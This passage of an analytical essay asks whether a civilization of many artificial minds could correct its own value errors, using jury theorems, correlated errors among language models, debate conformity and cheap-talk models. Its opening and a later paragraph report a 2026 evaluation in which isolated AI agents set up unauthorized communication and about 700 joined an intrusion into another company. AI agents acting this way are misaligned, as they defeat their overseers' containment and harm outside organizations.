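Formal rules may also fail to control what agents do. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation. Törnberg recounts that they found an unauthorized way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face. These agents weren't citizens and had no say in their rules, so the episode is weak evidence about how artificial voters would behave. It does suggest that formally separating agents won't guarantee that they act independently.

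Törnberg himself says that principles taken from human institutions may not work for artificial agents, and he proposes testing them. Unlike historians studying human societies, researchers could give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, vary only the institutions, and compare the results. For instance, they could plant known errors in scientific manuscripts and see which institutions catch more of them.

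A mistaken value is harder to plant, because researchers would need to know which value is right. Törnberg concedes that experiments can measure whether agents stick to a given objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. Researchers could still test part of the question by giving a population some general principles along with a profitable rule that violates them, then seeing whether the agents notice the contradiction and give up the rule. They could compare populations governed by one authority with populations governed by several to learn which arrangement is better at correcting errors by its own standards.

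## How many independent critics there really are

If a civilization's billion artificial minds are all copies of one mind, they share every blind spot, and for most purposes the civilization has only one critic. The number of independent critics depends on how many of the minds can be wrong separately.

### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

In the earlier calculation, 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time form a majority that is right about 98 percent of the time. This follows from a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and the voters are independent, so knowing that one was right doesn't change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, a group with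 an odd number of members, which avoids ties, becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

Suppose instead that the 101 voters judge for themselves only half the time. The other half, they all follow one shared signal, such as a respected newspaper, which is also right 60 percent of the time. Their majority will be right about 79 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79). A million voters would do hardly any better, because the limit is 80 percent.

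The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't make them independent. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the rest. The entry favours a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which adding voters still helps, but even an unlimited number will be wrong whenever their shared evidence is misleading. Artificial minds with the same training would share an influence of this kind on everything they think.

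Even a little deference can cancel the benefit of a large group. *Jury Theorems*, a separate survey by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes a model in which each voter sometimes follows an opinion leader and otherwise judges alone. If everyone's own judgement, including the leader's, is right with probability *p*, a huge group is almost certain to be right only if its members follow the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2*p*). When *p* is 0.6, that is one time in six. If they defer more often than that, most of the group will be wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so even millions of voters will be right 60 percent of the time, as often as the leader alone.

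### What a thousand judges are worth

Statisticians treat *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. A group of 1,000 judges with a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average vote, or how much it fluctuates from question to question. If each of *n* judges is right with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *k* independent judges it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, and the formula gives the *k* that makes the two variances equal. Adding judges averages away their individual errors but not the ones they share, so no number of them can count for more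 than 1/*r* independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth more than 1,000 with a correlation of 0.3. The same is true of numerical estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. According to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), the average estimate of independent judges can even be more accurate than that of a more expert panel whose members make the same mistakes.

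The formula doesn't directly predict a majority's accuracy, though. In the newspaper example, the correlation is 0.5, so the 101 voters count as about two independent ones, yet their majority is right 79 percent of the time. A majority of three independent voters of the same ability would be right only 65 percent of the time.

Besides voting, critics propose ideas, and the proposal step needs only one mind to think of the idea. Suppose a civilization has 1,000 minds, and each family of copies independently has a 1 percent chance of ever questioning the rulers' test for who matters. If every mind belongs to a different family, someone will almost certainly question it. With 100 families, the chance is 63 percent, and with three, it is 3 percent.

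Condorcet's theorem and the formula for correlated errors both assume a correct answer, since without one there are no errors to count. Philosophers dispute whether questions of value have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the answer needn't come from an objective morality and could come from standards the society already shares, provided that the vote itself doesn't determine the answer. This is close to defining "error" as a civilization's failure by its own standards, so the mathematics can apply whether errors are judged by those standards or by an objective morality.

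However, it can't show that voters judge values better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to think voters won't keep doing worse than chance: if they realized they were usually wrong, they could reverse all their judgments. But the workers' rulers get no feedback on who matters that would let them realize this, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained.

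### Can variety beat ability?

So far, variety has mattered only because it makes critics less likely to share the same errors. Lu Hong, a professor of finance, and Scott Page, a political scientist, went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), arguing that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individuals.

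In their simulation, the possible solutions to a problem lie on a ring, and each has a random height that represents how good it is. Each solver has a rule for where to look. One might check the points 3, 7 and 12 places ahead, move whenever it finds a higher one, and stop when it finds none. As *The Logic of Diversity* explains, the members of a team can take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, so the team is stuck only where every member is stuck. According to The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, random groups of 10, 20 and 40 solvers did better on average than groups of the best solvers. The best solvers tend to have similar rules, so they get stuck in the same places.

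Hong and Page also proved that a big random team will almost certainly beat an equally big team of top performers if the pool of candidates is large enough. They assumed that no solver always finds the best solution, but that whenever the search stops short of it, at least one solver can improve on the result.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. Their theorem is less surprising than it sounds. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random team is big enough that someone can help at every sticking point, so it practically never fails.

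The simulation has problems too. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated it, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when. Because the heights are random, a solver who does well on one landscape has learned little about the next, so expertise is almost useless. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, where neighbouring solutions are about equally good, teams of the best performers did better.

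The theorem is nearly trivial because it concerns a group of clones. That also makes it a poor argument about human committees, since nobody staffs them with clones. But it fits a civilization of artificial minds, which could easily do so, for example if twelve governments all chose the same capable mind.

The bigger difficulty is that Hong and Page's solvers all agree on which solutions are better. They search differently but always recognize a better solution when a teammate finds one. The rulers and the workers' defenders disagree about which outcomes are better, since freeing the workers is an improvement to one side and a major loss to the other. The theorem supports using varied methods to reach a shared goal, and a civilization can do that while everyone in it holds the same mistaken values.

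### When slower communication helps

Minds that start out varied can become alike by talking to one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). A group of scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is actually slightly better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment that looks better to them, observes how many patients recover, and shares the result with their neighbours in the network. They then update their beliefs by the rules of probability. If at some point everyone prefers the old treatment, nobody tests the new one again, so the mistake becomes permanent.

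If all the scientists hear every result, an early run of bad luck with the new treatment can lead them all to abandon it at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbors, the bad news spreads slowly, and some keep testing the treatment long enough to get better results. The ring takes longer to reach agreement but agrees on the better treatment more often. Zollman later found that stubbornness can also preserve useful disagreement, but that combining it with sparse communication can make disagreement last too long.

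In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the advantage of sparse networks mostly appears when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, small samples and only a slight difference between the treatments. On easier problems, fast communication saves time with little loss of accuracy.

The question of the workers is probably hard, but it involves arguments rather than patients. The first argument for the workers may be a bad one. If a billion minds all hear it refuted that afternoon, they may drop the subject, while a distant school that hadn't heard the refutation might find a better argument. Separate powers that communicate poorly would have such schools without planning to. A single power could also create them by keeping some research groups apart, but agreement would then be slower on everything those groups studied.

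### How alike current models are

Today's language models come from competing companies, but their errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

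Even independent judges would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. And where the answer key is mistaken, good models that give the right answer will appear to share an error. It is more troubling that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, models may become less independent as they improve.

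Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 percent. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error. Still, the result shows that having 20 places to apply can help very little, and an exile looking for a government that will listen could have the same trouble.

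In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly estimates how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent.

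Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Unanimity among such models is much weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

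Kohli roughly estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favours people, since the human majority set the correct answers. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. But tests using other tasks found similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) studied 13 models that graded other models' answers, and its correlations imply a ceiling of between 1.4 and 2 independent judges. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that its five models were worth 1.6.

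A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that a member of the group has found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. In terms of the four steps, the group was much better at proposal than at acceptance.

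These tests all use questions with set answers, but a new moral idea is more like open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models are strikingly alike there too. It reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this description. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the answers, along with dozens of rarer images. They also found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the similarity threshold the original study treated as convergence. Pairs in the original study passed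 it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

The rare images matter for proposing ideas, since an unusual idea has to appear only once. Schaeffer and colleagues could also increase the measured variety just by changing the prompt. But most of the rare images came from models that listed several metaphors. Among the answers that chose a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river. The members of a civilization might likewise list many moral views when asked, while nearly all of them act on the same one.

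### When debate helps and when it hurts

Discussion makes people's judgments less independent, but it also gives them each other's evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gain in competence should outweigh the loss of independence in most cases, though discussion can also spread misleading evidence. A human study described by Delaware Public Media suggested that a few groups whose members talked among themselves could produce better estimates than a much larger crowd of individuals. The study used trivia questions, on which few people have strong loyalties.

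Researchers have tried the same with language models, which exchange answers and reasons over several rounds before they vote. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which debate improved reasoning, but warns that models often conform to their peers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn and Satija (2025) mixed stronger and weaker models and found that debate could lower accuracy over time, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a peer's faulty reasoning, and tended to agree with it rather than challenge it.

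Copies of a single model may do no better. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debates among identical copies of three small models on two difficult sets of questions. The copies adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. The final vote discarded correct answers, which left accuracy as much as 32 percentage points below what the group would have scored by always keeping a correct answer once a copy produced one. Copies can also conform in how they act. The OpenAI agents that joined the July 2026 intrusion, for example, were many copies, and they did not restrain one another.

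Larger models, or models with clearer instructions for debating, might be better at resisting pressure from their peers. *The Cost of Consensus* found that small models got better results for the amount of computing used when each copy checked its own work alone. A civilization could combine the two methods by having its members record their judgments before they hear anyone else's. It could also keep the answers that lose the vote so that someone can return to them later.

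## Whether agents with different ultimate values can correct one another

A critic whose terminal values differ from a civilization's is less likely to share its blind spots. But the same difference may lead the civilization's rulers to reject the aims the critic's arguments rest on, or to suspect the critic of distorting the facts to get its way.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when one accepts a claim that the other rejects. They disagree in interest when one favours something the other opposes and neither is content to leave the other's preference alone. In his example, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. The first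 mentions that a Garbo film is showing, and the second that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each hopes the fact will change what the other wants, and this often works because what people want depends partly on what they believe.

Agents with different ultimate values sometimes can't correct one another. Stevenson imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing about a public dole. They might agree on every consequence of the payments and still disagree about whether the payments were good. He thought no rational method could settle such a dispute, though the sympathetic man might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other began to care. Stevenson saw nothing shameful in this kind of persuasion. But a gifted cynic could use it to talk the sympathetic man out of his sympathy, so a change in values caused by feeling alone is value drift rather than correction.

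Most real disputes are about both values and facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes a wage dispute in which the union and the company want different wages, but also disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford. They may not know how much of their dispute is about values until they have settled the facts.

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts, treat moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*. If they are right, either the sympathetic man or the cold one may hold a false belief. To correct it, the other man would still need an argument that the mistaken man accepts. Even if he accepted it, some philosophers think he could sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it.

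### What a critic with other values can expose

A critic can find a ruler's false factual beliefs and contradictions, the errors on which criticism works best, without sharing the ruler's aim. It can also point out a consequence the ruler has neglected or an exception the ruler makes for its own benefit, and it can present testimony from those harmed.

Suppose two of the civilization's ruling minds are called Builder and Carer. Builder values only achievement, such as proofs and discoveries, while Carer values only welfare, meaning how good or bad a mind's experiences are. Builder runs a mathematics project with millions of the short-lived workers, and Carer wants Builder to treat them better.

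Builder believes the workers feel nothing, so Carer first presents their testimony and measurements that support it. Builder checks the evidence and changes its mind. Carer has corrected a false belief, but Builder still treats the workers as it did before, because their distress has never mattered to it.

Carer then shows that distressed workers get 4 percent of their proofs wrong, while rested workers get only 1 percent wrong. This criticism changes what Builder does. If rest takes up 2 percent of working time, Builder gets about 97 correct proofs (0.98 × 99) in the time it used to get 96, so it lets the workers rest. If rest took up 5 percent, Builder would get only about 94 and would refuse. It would also withdraw the rest as soon as someone found a less time-consuming way to prevent mistakes.

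Carer next argues that Builder credits discoveries only to the ruling minds. Builder deletes some workers when they are halfway through an original proof. If achievement matters, theirs should too. Builder's only defense of the exception is that it is convenient, so it starts letting those workers finish.

Builder criticizes Carer's plans in turn. Carer wants to replace all research with a calm and pleasant life for everyone, but drops the plan when Builder shows that without engineers the power supply would fail within two centuries. Builder also notices that, among three other plans, Carer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Carer has to give up one of these preferences, though it needn't be the one Builder dislikes.

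In the end, Carer and Builder disagree about values. Carer says misery is bad whatever it produces, while Builder says a contented life that accomplishes nothing is a waste. Neither persuades the other, because neither has a false belief or a contradiction to give up. The debate does not help the workers whose tasks are routine and whose distress causes no errors.

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, argues that reality and consistency eliminate many positions. Anyone paying attention will eventually abandon a policy that fails, and consistency limits which beliefs can go together. For example, the Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that people are naturally bad and need ritual to improve them, while someone else might hold that people are naturally good and don't need it. According to the essay, the mixed positions make little sense, since if people are bad and ritual can't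 improve them, it is unclear what standard they are failing to meet.

That still leaves two consistent positions, and the essay conjectures that pairs of consistent positions will also remain on larger questions. For example, a person could consistently prefer a universe without life if they care only about preventing suffering, or a universe full of life if they think its joys outweigh its sorrows. A commenter doubted that the mixed positions in the Confucian example were incoherent. If the commenter is right, criticism eliminates fewer positions than the essay supposes.

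### Why a ruler may distrust its critic

Builder may be able to check Carer's claims about the workers. If it can't, it has to consider that Carer would gain by exaggerating. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their model concerns what later writers call cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify.

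*Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard example. In the workers' case, Carer knows how severe their distress is, a number *s* between 0 and 1, and Builder knows only that every value is equally likely. Builder decides how much to spend on relief. It would like to spend exactly *s*, because distress reduces output, while Carer would like it to spend *s* + *b*, where *b* is Carer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what Builder spends and what that side wanted.

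If Builder believed every number Carer reported, Carer would always report one that was too high. Builder knows this, so it can't trust exact reports. It may still be able to trust vague ones, where Carer says only "mild" or "severe" and Builder spends the average for that range.

Carer will report honestly only if it is indifferent between two neighboring messages when the distress is exactly on the boundary between their ranges. The amount it wants at that point must then be halfway between Builder's responses to the two messages, which requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *x*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be positive, Carer can have *N* distinguishable messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

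| Carer's bias (*b*) | Most messages possible | Reduction in Builder's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96 percent |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81 percent |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63 percent |
| 1/4 | 1 | none |

With a bias of 1/20, Carer can report whether the distress is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. A bias of 1/4 doesn't seem large for two minds that disagree about what matters, but it leaves Carer with only one message, which gives Builder no information. Builder then ignores Carer even when the workers are in agony and Carer says so. On average, both would do better if more information got through.

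The table shows the best case. Even if Builder and Carer have identical interests, there is always another equilibrium in which Builder ignores everything Carer says, so Carer has no reason to say anything informative.

But the bias depends on the question, not on how different the minds are overall. Builder and Carer both want the power supply to keep working, so Builder can believe Carer's warning about a faulty reactor. Carer may also be able to tell Builder credibly which of two things is better, even when it can't credibly say how good either is. In an example Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller doesn't care which sells, it can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Carer could likewise propose two relief schemes and tell Builder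 which would suit it better, as long as Carer has no secret favourite.

People also seem to be more honest and more trusting than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports an experiment in which senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Artificial minds might not share these habits unless their designers gave them a strong aversion to lying.

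### When opposed critics reveal more

Builder might learn more by consulting several critics, but how much more depends partly on whether they can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models of cheap talk and models of verifiable information, in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

When claims can be verified, competition can be very effective. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that even a naive decision-maker can make the choice it would have made with full information. This requires that whenever the evidence so far points to a wrong choice, some informed party prefers the right one and can prove its case. For example, Carer would produce its evidence if Builder were about to spend too little on relief, and a critic who wanted the money for telescopes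 would produce theirs if Builder were about to spend too much.

Cheap talk is harder to fix, because a second critic may repeat the first one's exaggeration. In *A Model Of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the experts won't reveal everything in a single round, though they may do so in a longer debate where they can rebut each other. Opposition helps only up to a point. In an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that a "cabinet of extremists" is worthless.

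Critics needn't be direct opponents if the decision has more than one dimension. Wolitzky explains a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini. Suppose Builder must decide how much to spend on relief and how much on repairs. Carer always wants more relief and an engineer always wants more repairs, but neither is biased about the other's concern. Builder can ask the engineer about the workers and Carer about the machinery. Neither gains by lying, so Builder learns everything. The method works for almost any pair of biases, but not if both lie along the same line, as when one critic wants more relief and the other wants less.

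Battaglini's result assumes that any combination of answers is possible. The economists Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that full honesty can fail without this assumption. If total spending has a limit, for example, Carer may understate the need for repairs to leave more money for relief. Since almost every real budget has a limit, Builder should expect to learn only part of the truth. Wolitzky notes that economists have done little work on how much a decision-maker would learn in such cases.

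Twelve powers with different values are therefore more useful as informants than twelve that want the same thing. Copies that share one bias reveal no more than a single copy would, even if they are perfectly informed and have no blind spots. But Builder benefits from critics with different values only if it knows which way each one leans and they don't secretly agree to support each other's exaggerations.

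All these models also take the decision-maker's goal as given. With enough opposed critics, Builder could learn exactly how much the workers suffer and still consider their suffering unimportant.

### Convinced, bought or forced

When argument fails, Carer can offer a trade. The philosopher Toby Ord called such exchanges "moral trade" in a 2015 paper. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

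They apply the idea to digital minds. Even if most people care little about such minds, a minority who care could pay the rest to treat them well, if good treatment were cheap enough. If better treatment costs Builder 1 unit of resources and is worth 5 units to Carer, any payment between 1 and 5 units leaves both better off.

The workers benefit immediately, but Builder hasn't changed its values. If Carer runs out of money, Builder will go back to its old practice. If Builder were convinced, it would continue without payment and would probably object if it found another power mistreating workers. Force has the same weakness as payment, since the improvement lasts only as long as someone can enforce it.

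But changes in conduct can change beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Builder's successors might similarly come to believe in a rule that Builder had adopted only for money. But pressure and habit could just as easily make a bad rule seem right, so the successors' belief in the rule would be no evidence that it was good.

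### Why different minds may not converge

Builder and Carer might agree if they thought for long enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with this kind of view, both in the long essay and in a shorter companion piece, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). They think most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it. They say that a surprising number of people who read their drafts did expect something like this agreement, and so thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future.

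People with very different moral views agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once technology lets each side pursue exactly what it values. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With enough power, the first might put minds into a state of uniform bliss, leaving them with few preferences for the second to satisfy.

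People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who have just set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers must still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. A commenter on the shorter piece noted that if reflection were a random walk, the expected distance between two views would grow with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This picture is useful if reasons don't guide reflection, but if good arguments do guide it, people who start with very different views could still come to agree.

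Past moral progress is only weak evidence that agents with different ultimate values will converge, because people today naturally approve of the history that led to their own values. Much of that progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which the workers may be unable to do.

The central argument is that different minds may not come to share the same values whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the correct view may seem alien to most minds. They might accept it without caring, or avoid learning it if accepting it would force them to care. If there are no moral facts, different minds would have little reason to reach the same answer. Even two agents who believe in maximizing pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such choices "free parameters"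 and see no reason why separate processes of reflection would settle them all in the same way.

Superintelligent advisers might not help, because a ruler could choose advisers who shared its starting beliefs and ask them only how to act on those beliefs, as politicians often do now.

The same commenter suggested that a minority who sincerely look for moral truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that catchier views might win instead. Neither offered evidence to settle the question.

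Another objection is that MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard. They ask whether a civilization would achieve most of the possible value, which on their view requires agreement about a great many details. Ending the workers' distress requires much less agreement. Minds that disagree about the best possible experience could still agree that distress is bad. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that open debate would lead to an ideal society, but much weaker reason to doubt that it could correct a gross error. It is still a reason not to rely on Builder, which sees nothing bad in distress.

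### Compromise and its limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. If most people want an ordinary utopia and a few want to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent agents could find more such bargains and might be able to make unbreakable contracts.

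Some bargains don't require dividing the resources. Builder and Carer could create minds that enjoy making great discoveries. Suppose each values resources in proportion to their amount, and by either one's standards this use of a resource is worth a fraction *h* of the best use. An equal split would give each half the value it could get from using everything its own way, so the shared project is better only if *h* is more than one half. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will be common among minds that always want more resources, because the best way to produce pleasure may have almost nothing in common with the best way to produce anything else.

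They also warn that similar values can make compromise harder. Two believers who each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer each other, but either could probably reach a deal with an environmentalist.

Threats are a more serious danger. Once Builder knows that Carer will give up resources to prevent suffering, it can threaten to create a billion distressed workers unless Carer gives up more. Carer may lose most of its resources even if Builder never carries out a threat. Minds with good values may also be less willing to make threats in return. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A legal system might prevent such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that the parties would agree to one or that it would last.

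MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will have an expected value of about 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1 percent. The new figure excludes the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. These are personal judgements, but they show how much he thinks compromise might add.

Compromise also requires that someone with the right values has something to trade. The workers own nothing, so they depend on a ruler like Carer. If 1 percent of possible rulers would care about them, the chance that at least one of twelve rulers chosen independently at random cares is about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114), compared with 1 percent for a single ruler.

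The expected share of power held by rulers who care about the workers is 1 percent with either one ruler or twelve, since a single caring ruler would control everything. Twelve rulers are better for the workers only if a caring ruler with a twelfth of the power can secure more than a twelfth of the protection that a caring sole ruler could give. That is likely if treating the workers decently takes few resources and the other eleven are willing to trade. If the others make threats or want all the resources for themselves, dividing power gives the workers little advantage.

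## What competition does to values

If a caring ruler starts with a twelfth of the power and spends part of its resources on its workers' comfort while the other eleven rulers put everything into growth, its share will shrink even if nobody attacks it or refutes its views. Selection pressure, the tendency of agents with some traits to gain numbers or resources faster than others, can therefore change what a civilization values even if no agent changes its own values.

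In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that selection might gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that if so, only a singleton could stop it. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that this won't happen, but he doesn't claim that it will.

### Fast copying and what it rewards

Bostrom's argument starts from how fast artificial minds could reproduce. Humans make little effort to have as many descendants as possible. A man who wanted that would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but few men do, because people want sex and children to raise rather than a large number of offspring. Humans also reproduce slowly, since a child takes about fifteen years to mature. Software minds could make copies that are already mature, and Bostrom thinks their numbers might double in days or less.

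No economy could keep up with unrestricted copying of minds, because the number of copies would grow exponentially. Even a civilization that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a fixed power of time. A government that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until minds could rarely afford another copy, and the minds that spent the least on anything other than copying would leave the most successors.

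Values already spread this way among humans. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes all birth control and whose women had an average of nine children. The community grew through births rather than by persuading outsiders.

A trait can help minds multiply without being worth having. Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, people upload themselves by scanning their brains and running them as software. Engineers then learn to separate the parts of these minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect parts from different people. An upload that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm does its accounts more cheaply than one that uses its own. It then rents language, and eventually the part that makes decisions about its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient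 and gradually lose out. The result may be a rich and sophisticated economy in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

Engineers might find that the parts work well only in combinations that resemble a human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but have little to enjoy. A taste for humour, love, art and games helped human ancestors to reproduce, but it may not help a mind whose competitors do only dull, repetitive work, perhaps for tiny gains in some measure of output.

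Some of these activities might survive as ways of showing off. People dance and joke partly to display qualities that others can't observe directly, much as peacocks grow extravagant tails. Bostrom is sceptical, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today check bank statements rather than a client's Rolex. And some costly displays are worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

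Evolution produced consciousness and reason on Earth, but that gives us little reason to trust where it will lead next. Even if life had died out before reaching that stage on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of progress.

In either scenario, a population could lose love and art even if everyone in it correctly believed that both matter, because the minds that made time for them would leave fewer copies.

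### Changing what competition rewards

A civilization could try to prevent harmful kinds of mind. Error-correcting codes can nearly eliminate random copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or exchange parts, and nobody could predict all the results. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves. A ban strict enough to stop every dangerous variant would forbid individual experimentation, which Bostrom considers bad in itself.

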